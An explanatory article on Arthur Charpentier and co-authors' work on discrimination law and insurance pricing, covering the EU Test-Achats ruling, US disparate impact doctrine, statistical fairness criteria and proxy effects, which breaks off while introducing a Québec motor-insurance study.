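# Arthur Charpentier on discrimination law and the regulation of insurance pricing

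## Discrimination in law and the European ruling on sex in insurance prices

Insurers charge people different prices for the same cover because they expect some customers to cost more in claims than others. Discrimination law limits the grounds on which a business may treat people differently. The two conflict when a characteristic such as sex, race or disability helps to predict claims, and legislators have been trying to resolve this since at least the 1880s. A protected variable, written S in formulas, is a characteristic that should not disadvantage people under law or policy.

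Arthur Charpentier, an actuary who studies this conflict, is a professor of mathematics at the Université du Québec à Montréal and also holds a post at the Université de Rennes in France. In 2022 the Institut Louis Bachelier, a French finance research institute, published his long report on the subject, *Insurance: Discrimination, Biases & Fairness*. According to Jean-Michel Beacco's introduction, the report arose from a worry that insurers now sort customers so finely that they threaten the pooling of risk on which insurance depends. Springer published his book *Insurance, Biases, Discrimination and Fairness* in 2024. From 2023 to 2026 Charpentier also led a research project for the SCOR Foundation, the charitable arm of a French reinsurer. According to the foundation's *Fairness of predictive models*, the project aimed to reduce bias in the algorithms that price individual policies. Much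 of his work is joint, including his account of the European ruling on sex, which he wrote with Laurence Barry of the Chaire PARI, a research chair in Paris.

### Why insurers sort people by risk

The pure premium is the expected cost of a policyholder's claims, before the insurer adds expenses and profit. If Y is the cost of those claims, the pure premium for a whole group is the average, E[Y]. Barry and Charpentier (2022) point out in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that without competition, charging everyone this average would be sufficient.

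Competition prevents insurers from charging everyone the same price. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost 300 euros a year on average and the other half cost 500. A flat price of 400 covers the total cost. Then a rival learns to tell the two groups apart and offers the lower-cost group cover at 320. Those customers leave, and the first insurer loses an average of 100 euros on each remaining customer until it raises its price to 500. The flat price disappears even though neither insurer is prejudiced against any customers. Actuaries call this threat of losing lower-cost customers to a rival anti-selection.

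There is a tidy way to write down what happens as the sorting gets finer. Let Θ stand for everything that determines a person's risk. Barry and Charpentier split the variance of claims in two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

E[Var(Y | Θ)] is the variance due to luck that remains even when the insurer knows each person's risk exactly. Var(E[Y | Θ]) measures how much people's expected costs differ. It equals 10,000 in the example, since each half's expected cost is 100 euros from the average. Under perfect sorting, the insurer bears the first term and policyholders bear the second through unequal premiums. Under a flat price, the insurer would bear both.

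Nobody observes a policyholder's underlying risk, Θ, so insurers approximate it with characteristics such as age, address and type of car. People can object to any of these choices. Defenders of this sorting appeal to actuarial fairness, the idea that each policyholder should pay in proportion to expected losses. The rival principle is solidarity, under which protected groups share costs even where their expected losses differ.

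### The legal terms in Europe and the United States

European law on sex and insurance starts from the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), which covers access to goods and services. Article 2 defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably, on grounds of sex, than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary.

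An insurer that charges men more because they are men discriminates directly, provided that men and women are in a comparable situation. An insurer that charges more for powerful cars, which men drive more often, can at most be accused of indirect discrimination, and may well defend itself successfully. The definition of direct discrimination contains no such general defence, which is why so much litigation is about what counts as "comparable".

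The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment covers both openly treating similar people differently and using a neutral rule with intent to discriminate. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice can create liability even without intent if its effects fall more heavily on a protected group, unless the defendant can justify it. Calkins and Walz, in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, note that federal courts have long read the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 statute against housing discrimination, as prohibiting both.

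American insurance regulation developed around a different standard. State rating laws typically require that rates be "not unfairly discriminatory". Barry and Charpentier trace the phrase to the Kansas insurance regulator, who in 1909 took it to mean that an insurer treats similar people in the same way. Regulators have usually understood "similar" to mean similar in expected cost. On that reading, a price difference is unfair when expected costs do not justify it. A factor that predicts losses is therefore allowed even if its burden falls mostly on one racial group, although such a burden is the starting point for a disparate impact claim.

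This conflict predates both doctrines. Massachusetts banned race-based life insurance premiums in 1884. In 1896 the statistician Frederick Hoffman, backed by the insurer Prudential, published a book on the higher mortality of Black Americans. Hoffman argued that equal rates would be statistically inequitable, and that an insurer could therefore comply with the law only by refusing to insure Black customers. The effect, as Barry and Charpentier recount, was to make Black Americans uninsurable, so the ban on race-based premiums did little to help them.

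Disparate impact law applies to only some insurance. No general federal statute prohibits discrimination in insurance, but HUD, the US housing department, and several federal courts have applied the Fair Housing Act to home insurance. Employment law covers benefits people get through their jobs. In *Norris* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an employer's retirement plan may not pay women less per month because women as a class live longer. That decision doesn't cover annuities or car insurance that people buy on their own. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance largely to the states and shields their insurance laws from general federal statutes that would impair them, which gives insurers another argument against federal claims.

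Federal policy has meanwhile turned against disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 calls it "pernicious" and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Trump Administration Likely to Shield Property Insurers From 'Disparate Impact' Liability*, concludes that it violates the Constitution. The order, as quoted by the law blog Financial Services Perspectives, commits the government to eliminating its use "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. The proposal was still pending in late April, when Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that it would remove HUD's written test for shifting the burden of proof between the parties. The Transportation and Education Departments have gone further and rescinded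 their rules, as Shepardson (2026) reported in June in *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* and ABC News reported in July in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The Fair Housing Act is still in force, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group that welcomed the announcement (NFHA, 2026). An American home insurer therefore faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did two years ago, but private plaintiffs and some states can still sue.

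### The Test-Achats case

Article 5(1) of the European directive set the unisex rule. In contracts concluded after 21 December 2007, an insurer's use of sex as a factor must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals. Article 5(2) allowed a member state to decide, before that date, to exempt proportionate differences where sex was "a determining factor" in assessing the risk, based on relevant and accurate data. The state had to ensure that the data were published and updated, and had to review its decision after five years. The directive set no end date for the exemption.

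Juliane Kokott was the Advocate General in the case, a member of the Court who gives the judges an independent opinion that does not bind them. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Kokott (2010) recalled that the European Commission's original proposal did not contain the exemption, and that the Commission had then considered sex-based premiums incompatible with equal treatment. By the time of the hearing, the Commission was defending the exemption and could not plausibly explain why it had changed its mind.

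Every member state used the exemption for at least one kind of insurance. Belgium used it only for life insurance, through a law of 21 December 2007. In June 2008 the consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul that law, arguing that it violated equality between men and women. Since the law did only what the directive allowed, the Belgian court asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg whether Article 5(2) itself was valid. All the governments and EU institutions that took part argued that it was valid.

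In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the exemption in Article 5(2) of the directive on 1 March 2011. The Court tested the exemption against Articles 21 and 23 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights because the directive's preamble refers to them. Those articles prohibit sex discrimination and require equality between men and women in all areas. The Court accepted that the legislature may choose when to act on equality and may act gradually. Once it acts, though, its measures must contribute coherently to the goal and may include only transitional periods or exceptions of limited scope. Article 5(2) had no time limit, so the unequal treatment could have lasted indefinitely.

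The Council, which represents the member states' governments, objected that equal treatment applies to comparable situations, and that men's and women's situations may not be comparable if they present different risks. The Court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the measure. The directive was meant to introduce unisex premiums, and its preamble used the word "exemptions" for departures from them. The directive therefore rested on the assumption that men and women were comparable for insurance purposes.

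The Court declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012, just under 22 months after the ruling and five years after the unisex rule took effect. It did not answer the narrower Belgian question, which concerned only life insurance. Kokott had proposed a three-year transition, after which future premiums under existing contracts would also have had to be the same for both sexes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the unisex rule covers only new contracts. As a result, according to *Injustice by Generalization*, an article on the case in the *German Law Journal*, customers rushed to sign cheaper contracts under the old rules in the autumn of 2012, and two pricing regimes will run side by side for a long time.

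The guidelines also allow insurers to collect data on sex and use it to set reserves, price reinsurance and target advertising. Insurers may use it to interpret medical results, since normal haemoglobin levels differ between men and women. But they may not let sex cause differences in individuals' premiums.

Under the Commission's guidelines, insurers may use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Engine size meets this test in motor insurance, even if men on average drive more powerful cars, but a driver's height or weight does not. The Commission gives no method for judging the many factors in between, such as occupation, which may predict accidents partly independently of sex and partly because it correlates with sex. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind the Court.

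### Barry and Charpentier's reading

Barry and Charpentier place the ruling within a history of complaints about insurance classes. Some classes had nothing to do with risk and reflected only prejudice. Others were correlated with risk but did not cause it. In American lawsuits of the 1980s over sex in car insurance, for example, the plaintiffs argued that women had cheaper claims because they drove fewer miles, so mileage was the legitimate factor. Other critics accept that a factor causes losses but still object to its use, for instance because nobody chooses it.

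They find that last complaint in Test-Achats. They borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which follows from a person's choices, and brute luck, which does not. They read the judge as implying that insurers may price the risks people choose, while the community should bear the rest. As evidence, they quote a sentence they attribute to the judge in the 2011 decision, which calls sex, like race and ethnic origin, "an inseparable characteristic of the insured person".

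That sentence is not in the judgment, and the Court's reasoning does not depend on choice or control. It comes from paragraph 50 of Kokott's opinion, delivered five months earlier, where the wording is slightly different: gender is "a characteristic which is inseparably linked to the insured person" and over which that person has no influence. Barry and Charpentier make the same mistake with a passage on how work, diet and other habits affect life expectancy, crediting it to "the European judge" when it comes from paragraph 62 of the opinion.

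The error matters because the opinion and the judgment rest on different grounds. Kokott considered the use of sex in pricing incompatible with equal treatment as such. The Court held only that an exemption without an end date contradicted the directive's purpose. It reached the result Kokott recommended but did not take up the argument about unchosen characteristics.

The luck distinction only loosely fits even Kokott's argument. Her remark about lack of influence serves to put sex on the same footing as race, and her list of what actually affects life expectancy includes economic and social conditions, which people often do not choose. The distinction fits the law after the ruling no better. Under the Commission's guidelines, insurers may charge a woman more if she has a family history of breast cancer, which she did not choose. They may also still use age and disability. Barry and Charpentier's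 account plausibly explains why many people find sex-based prices unfair, but it does not describe what the Court decided.

Their related suggestion that "the judge" seems to encourage pricing by behaviour is better supported, since Kokott did contrast sex with the habits that actually shape a person's risk. The market also moved towards pricing by behaviour. They cite a comment from the reinsurer Munich Re that the directive gave an "added push" to telematics insurance, which uses a device in the car to record how somebody drives.

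### A legal objection and the best answer to it

Legal scholars who criticise the ruling object that nobody has yet shown that sex-based pricing is always incompatible with non-discrimination. The judgment is vulnerable to this objection because the Court relied on the directive's assumption that men and women are comparable. A legislature might therefore avoid the ruling altogether by writing a different assumption into its text, and the Commission comes close to conceding this in its guidelines. A woman's life expectancy is the same whether or not her employer arranged her pension, yet the guidelines explain that a separate directive on occupational pensions still allows different benefits for men and women where actuarial data justify them, partly because it was drafted "in a very different way".

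The best answer is in Kokott's opinion rather than the judgment. She accepted that insurers must assess people in groups, since exact predictions about individuals are hardly possible. But she noted that the Court had never accepted statistics alone as a justification for direct discrimination. Insurers would have to show with certainty that men and women differ in a relevant way, and they can't do that with averages when jobs, diet, drinking and exercise also affect the result and no longer divide neatly by sex. In her view, sex is a "substitute criterion" for features that are harder to record, and convenience does not justify using it. She also did not accept higher premiums for some customers as a justification, and no party had claimed that unisex rates would seriously endanger the finances of private insurers.

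This argument meets the objection better than the Court did, because it would hold however a legislature drafted the exemption. Its weakness is that age is a substitute criterion in much the same sense, and appears in the same list of prohibited grounds in Article 21 of the Charter. Kokott's opinion distinguishes the two by observing that a person's age changes naturally and a person's sex does not. That is a reason to tolerate age-based prices, since most people pay both the young and the old rate over their lives, but it has nothing to do with how well either factor predicts a claim.

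## How the legal terms become statistical tests

A court can decide what "comparable" means one case at a time, but an insurer or regulator checking millions of premiums needs a definition it can compute. Charpentier has approached this problem with Barry by sorting past complaints about insurance classes into kinds, and with other co-authors by writing the legal notions as conditions on probabilities.

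### Three kinds of bias

Barry and Charpentier find three kinds of bias in the historical disputes. In one, risk classes are inaccurate, by mistake or out of prejudice. They cite Hoffman, who compared Black and white mortality using selected or partial populations. They match this kind with disparate treatment, the only legal counterpart they name for any of the three. The match is loose because disparate treatment does not require a statistical error. The employer in *Norris* lost even though its longevity figures were right.

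Other classes, of which redlining is the standard example, reflect a real correlation with losses that is not causal. In the 1930s a federal agency mapped more than 200 American cities and outlined in red the districts it considered riskiest for mortgages. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023) recount in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* that those districts had many run-down buildings and a high proportion of Black residents. A premium that reflects the state of the housing might be legitimate, and one that reflects the residents' race would not be, but data on whole districts can hardly separate the two. The closest legal notion is indirect discrimination, or disparate impact. But Barry and Charpentier add that insurers began to draw such boundaries after laws had banned race as a factor, and that intent to discriminate would make the practice disparate treatment.

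The remaining kind covers true causes of loss that a society decides not to price. For example, a gene can cause an illness, so a difference in health insurance prices based on genetic data would be accurate, but most countries forbid it and spread the cost over everyone. This comes closest to a ban on direct discrimination that applies even when the statistics are right, like the European rule on sex.

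A disputed cause is often hard to tell from a mere correlation. When American regulators held hearings on credit scores, insurers argued that a good score reflects careful behaviour. Consumer representatives replied that the scores predicted whether people would file a claim after an accident, not whether they would have one, and that the real cause was their economic position. Barry and Charpentier first present this dispute as one about an unacceptable cause, but in their later summary, in *Melting contestation* (2023), they list credit scores among the non-causal correlations.

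### Disparate treatment and disparate impact as formulas

In the formulas, Y is a policyholder's actual losses, Ŷ the premium, X the permitted variables and S the protected variable. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing*, define the absence of disparate treatment as

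Ŷ ⊥ S | X

Among people with the same permitted characteristics, the premium must not depend on the protected variable. They also propose an approximate check, since few customers are exactly alike. For each woman in the portfolio, the insurer finds the men whose characteristics are closest to hers, subtracts their average premium from hers, and averages these gaps over all the women. The result depends heavily on how the insurer measures closeness, which they call the method's main limitation.

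Their disparate impact measure is a ratio:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)

Here Ŷ = 1 stands for a favourable decision, such as accepting an application, and a ratio near one indicates a fairer model. Using unfavourable decisions instead can give a very different ratio. If an insurer accepts 95% of one group and 90% of the other, the ratio of acceptances is about 0.95, but the ratio of refusals is 0.5. The terminology also varies. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, call a version of this ratio the "p-rule" and use "disparate impact" for the difference between the two probabilities.

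The usual threshold for the ratio is 80%. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, traces it to guidelines on employment tests that a California state committee issued in October 1972. Federal agencies adopted this four-fifths rule in their Uniform Guidelines of 1978. They compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). An employer that hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the threshold.

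The rule concerns hiring, not insurance, and its future is doubtful even there. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, the National Law Review noted, but rescission would not stop other agencies from applying the guidelines. If the guidelines are rescinded, statisticians can still use the ratio, but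 the 80% figure would lose much of its legal authority.

### Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity

Moriah and colleagues define three criteria for comparing groups. Each has a strong form, which concerns whole distributions, and a weak form, which concerns only averages.

Demographic parity, Ŷ ⊥ S, requires premiums to have the same distribution in every protected group. The weak form requires only the same average, so E[Ŷ | S = s] = E[Ŷ] for every group s. Moriah and colleagues consider demographic parity most useful when past unfairness has distorted the loss data, because it does not use Y.

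Equalised odds requires Ŷ ⊥ S | Y, meaning that among people with the same actual losses, premiums do not depend on the protected variable. The weak form is E[Ŷ | S = s, Y] = E[Ŷ | Y]. In an example from Grari and colleagues, if young drivers have more claims, demographic parity makes older drivers pay more than they cost, whereas equalised odds still lets premiums follow claims. The criterion suits insurance less well than this example suggests, because most drivers have no claim in a given year. It therefore largely compares claim-free people with one another, and being claim-free is partly luck. A young driver who had no accident by chance was still a worse risk when the insurer set the price.

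Predictive parity requires that, among people charged the same premium, losses do not depend on the protected variable (Y ⊥ S | Ŷ). The weak form requires this only of average losses (E[Y | S = s, Ŷ] = E[Y | Ŷ]). Of the three criteria, predictive parity is the closest to the American standard that rates be "not unfairly discriminatory", because people who pay the same also cost the same. But it is easy to satisfy on its own. An insurer could charge a high-cost group 200 euros and a low-cost group 300, and predictive parity would hold, since no two people from different groups pay the same premium. Charpentier lists a stricter condition, good calibration, which excludes this case by requiring that people charged a given amount also cost that amount on average.

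### Why a premium needs different measures

The disparate impact ratio works for decisions with two outcomes. A premium can take thousands of values, so there is no single favourable result to count.

Comparing average premiums, the obvious substitute, misses many differences between groups. In the motor insurance data that Charpentier and colleagues use, the average probability of a claim in a year is 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women, against 8.67% overall. Raising every woman's predicted probability by 5.8% and lowering every man's by 3% equalises the averages. They call this "a bit too simplistic" because the two distributions can still differ in shape. Suppose everyone in group A pays 250 euros, while half of group B pays 100 and the other half pays 400. Both groups pay 250 euros on average, but nobody in group B pays that amount.

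The Wasserstein distance measures this kind of difference. Line up each group from the lowest premium to the highest, pair the people at the same relative rank, and take the gap within each pair. In its most common version, the distance is the square root of the average squared gap:

W₂ = ( ∫₀¹ (F_A⁻¹(u) − F_B⁻¹(u))² du )^½

where F_A⁻¹(u) is the premium at rank u in group A, with u running from 0 (the cheapest) to 1 (the dearest). Every pair in the example differs by 150 euros, so the distance is 150 euros. Strong demographic parity holds exactly when the distance is zero.

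An older measure, total variation, is the largest difference, over all sets of premiums, between the two groups' probabilities of paying a premium in that set. It too is zero only when the distributions match, but it ignores how far apart the premiums are. If all men pay 250 euros and all women pay 251, total variation is one, its maximum, just as it would be if women paid 500. The Wasserstein distance is 1 euro in the first case and 250 euros in the second.

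Some protected variables, such as age, are not a choice between two groups. Ordinary correlation is a poor guide here because it detects mainly straight-line relationships. If the youngest and oldest drivers both pay more than the middle-aged, the correlation between age and premium could be close to zero even though age strongly affects the price. Grari and colleagues and Moriah and colleagues therefore use the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi coefficient, or HGR:

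HGR(Ŷ, S) = max over f and g of correlation( f(Ŷ), g(S) )

HGR is the highest correlation that any choice of functions f and g can produce by rescaling the two variables. For the drivers, a function that scores people by their distance from middle age would reveal the pattern. HGR is zero only if the variables are independent, and it reaches one when one of them fully determines the other. A version that holds Y fixed tests equalised odds. Nobody can search every possible function, so analysts have to approximate HGR. It also has no units. If men pay 250 euros and women pay 251, HGR equals one, so it is good for detecting dependence but bad for judging whether the amount matters.

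### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose that a premium satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity. The probability of a loss y in group s is an average over the premiums p that its members pay:

P(Y = y | S = s) = Σₚ P(Y = y | Ŷ = p, S = s) × P(Ŷ = p | S = s)

By predictive parity, the probability of a loss at a given premium is the same in every group. By demographic parity, so is the share of people paying that premium. Both references to S drop out:

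P(Y = y | S = s) = Σₚ P(Y = y | Ŷ = p) × P(Ŷ = p) = P(Y = y)

The groups must therefore have identical losses. If they do not, no premium can satisfy both criteria, however good the data or the algorithm.

In a simple example, two groups are the same size, and each member has at most one claim a year, which costs 1,000 euros. The probability of a claim is 30% in one group and 20% in the other, so expected losses per member are 300 and 200 euros. A group's loss ratio, its losses divided by its premiums, shows how much of its own cost the group pays.

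| | One price of 250 | Prices of 300 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio, higher-cost group | 120% | 100% |
| Loss ratio, lower-cost group | 80% | 100% |
| Wasserstein distance between premiums | 0 euros | 100 euros |
| Demographic parity | Yes | No |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No |
| Predictive parity | No | Yes |

The insurer breaks even whether it charges one price or a separate price for each group. The single price is a form of solidarity, because each member of the lower-cost group pays 50 euros towards the other group's claims. Separate prices follow actuarial fairness. The single price satisfies equalised odds only because it carries no information about anyone's claims.

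The proof applies only to exact equality, so an insurer can still compromise, but someone has to decide how much of each inequality to accept. For example, prices of 275 and 225 would halve the gap in premiums and give loss ratios of about 109% and 89%.

### Where the formulas depart from the law

The disparate treatment formula is too easy to satisfy. Any model that omits S satisfies it, because the premium then depends only on X, and people with the same X pay the same. An insurer that prices by address in order to keep out Black customers would pass, although American law would treat this as disparate treatment. So would an insurer that prices by height as a stand-in for sex, which the European Commission's guidelines rule out. Moriah and colleagues acknowledge that the formula overlooks the relationships between X and S.

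Some attempts to help also fail under the same formula. Once an insurer adjusts men's and women's premiums to equalise the averages, a man and a woman with the same car and driving record pay different amounts. Barry and Charpentier conclude from the European ban on sex-based prices that an insurer can never both equalise the groups and treat otherwise identical people alike. That is too strong, because a single flat price does both, and so does a price based only on variables unrelated to sex. Both prices are less accurate, though, because the insurer has to discard information that predicts claims.

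Demographic parity has the opposite fault, since it counts every difference between groups, even a justified one. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022), an outside critique, shows this with a constructed example. Expected losses depend on one permitted variable, and the protected variable adds no information about them. In one insurer's portfolio the two variables happen to be slightly correlated, so pricing by the permitted variable violates demographic parity. A competitor whose customers show no such correlation could price by the same variable without violating it. The paper points out that the European guidelines allow the variable in either case.

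Their price also fails equalised odds and predictive parity, which they find puzzling. The predictive parity failure is less serious than it sounds, because it comes entirely from how widely losses vary around their average. In this example, people who pay the same premium have the same expected losses whatever their group, so the weak form of predictive parity holds. That is enough for a pure premium, which is only meant to match expected losses.

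Conditional demographic parity, a variant in Charpentier's survey, allows for justification by comparing only people who share the same values of a "legitimate" subset of the permitted variables. It is ordinary demographic parity if no variable is legitimate and the disparate treatment formula if all of them are. The legal argument is about which variables are legitimate, and that must be settled before the formula can be computed. The four-fifths rule also leaves out justification, because its ratio measures only adverse impact, while the guidelines that contain it, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), define a procedure with adverse impact as discrimination "unless justified".

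None of the formulas above measures intent. Two insurers might charge identical prices by address, one because old wiring causes fires and the other to avoid Black customers. Every formula would give the same result for both.

The formulas also take the choice of S as given. In *Melting contestation*, Barry and Charpentier argue that groups gain recognition as protected only through public debate and sometimes legal action. The results vary by place. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance via Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) includes a table of the rating factors that American states and Canadian provinces allow. In the table, North Carolina prohibits insurers from using sex but permits credit history, while Ontario does the reverse.

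## Why leaving out the protected variable is not enough

An insurer can obey a ban on a variable by deleting it from the pricing model, which also satisfies the disparate treatment formula. In *A fair price to pay*, Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025) agree that deletion prevents direct discrimination, but argue that it does not address proxy effects, the part of a permitted variable's influence on price that comes from its association with the protected variable S. They argue that this problem is worst when an insurer feeds many permitted variables to a powerful algorithm.

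### How S gets back into the price

Suppose two towns, A and B, are the same size. In town A, 80% of residents have S = 1, and in town B 20% do. Insuring a driver costs 200 euros a year, plus 100 if the driver lives in town A and another 100 if the driver has S = 1. A driver in town A costs 400 euros with S = 1 and 300 without, and a driver in town B costs 300 with S = 1 and 200 without.

Now the insurer deletes S and keeps the town. In its past claims data, four-fifths of the drivers in town A cost 400 euros and one-fifth cost 300, so the best single prediction for the town is 380. For town B it is 220. Living in town A itself adds 100 euros to a driver's cost, but the model adds 160. The other 60 comes from S, whose effect the model now partly counts as an effect of the town.

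The model never has to guess anyone's S for this to happen. It only has to fit the average claim in each town, and that average already contains the mix of groups. Lindholm and colleagues express the general case as an identity:

E[Y | X = x] = Σₛ E[Y | X = x, S = s] × P(S = s | X = x)

The last term is the share of people with characteristics x who belong to group s. Deleting the column for S from the data does not change these shares.

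A proxy effect arises only if S is associated with higher or lower losses among people with the same permitted characteristics, and those characteristics carry some information about S. Adding permitted variables usually reveals more about S, because the share of each protected group among people with the same characteristics moves closer to zero or one. If the permitted variables together identified S perfectly, everyone would pay the same premium as if the model included S.

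Banning the proxies too would remove information about real risk. The town in this example is a cause of losses as well as a signal of S, and many ordinary rating factors are like that. In the simulated portfolio of *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), gender is statistically linked to smoking status, so premiums that ignore gender still discriminate indirectly. Yet few people would want a health insurer to ignore smoking. In *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) speak of proxy effects rather than proxies because even a valid risk factor can have a proxy effect.

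This makes the European Commission's test for correlated factors look incomplete. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, read European law as barring insurers from pricing on sex, directly or indirectly. The Commission's guidelines are looser. The town would pass their test because it is a true risk factor, and the test does not limit the insurer to the 100 euros that the town explains, so the insurer could apparently charge the full 160.

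### Five premiums

Côté, Côté and Charpentier sort pricing methods into five families according to how they treat S, and their 2026 paper gives an example formula for each. The best-estimate premium uses everything the insurer knows:

μ_B(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

The unaware premium is the best prediction from the permitted variables alone:

μ_U(x) = E[Y | X = x]

The aware premium uses S in estimation and then averages it out:

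μ_A(x) = Σₛ μ_B(x, s) × P(S = s)

To calculate the aware premium, the insurer first fits the best-estimate model with S included. It then calculates each customer's premium for every possible value of S and averages the results, weighting each by that group's share of the whole portfolio. The weights are the same for everyone, so an address can no longer raise a premium by serving as a proxy for S. In town A, the aware premium is half of 400 plus half of 300, or 350 euros. This formula is the discrimination-free price that Lindholm and colleagues (2022) present in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*. They note that it works with any statistical model but generally requires insurers to collect the protected data.

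The corrective premium aims at equal premiums across groups:

μ_C(x, s) = Tₛ{μ_B(x, s)}

Here Tₛ is the function that maps the best-estimate premiums of group s onto a distribution common to all groups. It keeps people in the same order within their group, so those with the lowest best-estimate premiums in each group still pay the least.

The hyperaware premium is the closest approximation to the corrective premium that the permitted variables allow:

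μ_H(x) = E[μ_C(X, S) | X = x]

The table uses the simplest corrective premium, which equalises only the average premiums of the two groups. It takes 80 euros off every premium in the S = 1 group and adds 80 euros to every premium in the other.

| Premium | Sets price on S? | Town A, S = 1 | Town A, S = 0 | Town B, S = 1 | Town B, S = 0 | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | Yes | 400 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 160 |
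| Unaware | No | 380 | 380 | 220 | 220 | 96 |
| Aware | No | 350 | 350 | 250 | 250 | 60 |
| Hyperaware | No | 332 | 332 | 268 | 268 | 38 |
| Corrective | Yes | 320 | 380 | 220 | 280 | 0 |

Only the best-estimate and corrective premiums charge two otherwise identical people differently because of S, and they do so in opposite directions. Under the corrective premium, a town A resident with S = 1 costs 400 euros and pays 320, while a neighbour who costs 300 pays 380. If S were sex, the European unisex rule would forbid this, whatever the insurer's motive. Without using S, the insurer could close the gap only by charging both towns the same, which would also remove the 100-euro difference that is really due to the town. The aware premium seems compatible with the unisex rule, since it uses S only in estimation.

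Côté and colleagues call the difference between the unaware and aware premiums proxy vulnerability. When S has two values, subtracting one formula from the other gives

μ_U(x) − μ_A(x) = [P(S = 1 | X = x) − P(S = 1)] × [μ_B(x, 1) − μ_B(x, 0)]

The first bracket measures how much the characteristics x reveal about S, and the second measures how much losses differ with S among people who share those characteristics. The result is (0.8 − 0.5) × 100 = 30 euros for town A and −30 euros for town B.

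Everyone in town A pays those 30 euros, whatever their own S. A resident there with S = 1 costs 400 and one with S = 0 costs 300, but both pay 380, so the resident with S = 1 still pays less than her actuarial cost. In town B, a resident with S = 1 gains from the proxy effect, paying 220 instead of 250. The S = 1 group as a whole still loses, because most of its members live in town A, but a proxy effect does not reliably show how any one member of a protected group fares.

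### Three dimensions of fairness

Côté and colleagues organise the choice among the five premiums around three dimensions of fairness: actuarial fairness (premiums follow expected losses), solidarity (protected groups share costs) and causality. Causality requires each rating variable to affect the price only as much as it affects losses, with no contribution from its link to S.

Actuarial fairness comes first in the best-estimate and unaware premiums, causality in the aware premium, and solidarity in the hyperaware and corrective premiums. Causality is a newer criterion, added to an older debate between actuarial fairness and solidarity. Under this criterion, average premiums may differ between groups if permitted variables that cause losses explain the difference, which is why the aware premium leaves a gap of 60 euros in the two towns. These variables need not be within anyone's control.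 Côté and colleagues, for example, accept age where its causal link to risk is well supported.

No premium can fully satisfy all three unless S is unrelated to everything else in the data, a result related to the conflict between demographic parity and predictive parity. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, find a similar limit for a different remedy, merging price classes until each contains a similar mix of protected groups. They prove that beyond a certain degree of similarity, the insurer can no longer charge every customer a price that matches their risk. Merging towns A and B would make the price class uninformative about S, but everyone would pay 300 euros, whether they cost the insurer 200 or 400.

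Côté and colleagues also claim that any complaint about fairness can be reduced to a breach of one of the three dimensions or a trade-off between them. That seems too strong, since they set intent aside from the start. In their closing discussion, though, they leave open whether the three dimensions are exhaustive.

### The Québec study

Toy examples can't show how large proxy effects are in practice. To measure them, Côté and colleagues obtained data from an insurer on about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. The insurance covered material damage in accidents where the driver was at fault. About 97% of the records show no claim, and the average cost was around 190 Canadian dollars a year.

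Côté and colleagues treated credit score as the protected variable, S, and split it into high and low, with about 40% of the sample in the low group. Québec insurers could legally use credit scores at the time, but the researchers chose the variable because of its links to income, race and other characteristics. They kept 16 permitted variables describing the driver, the vehicle and the territory, and estimated premiums with LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

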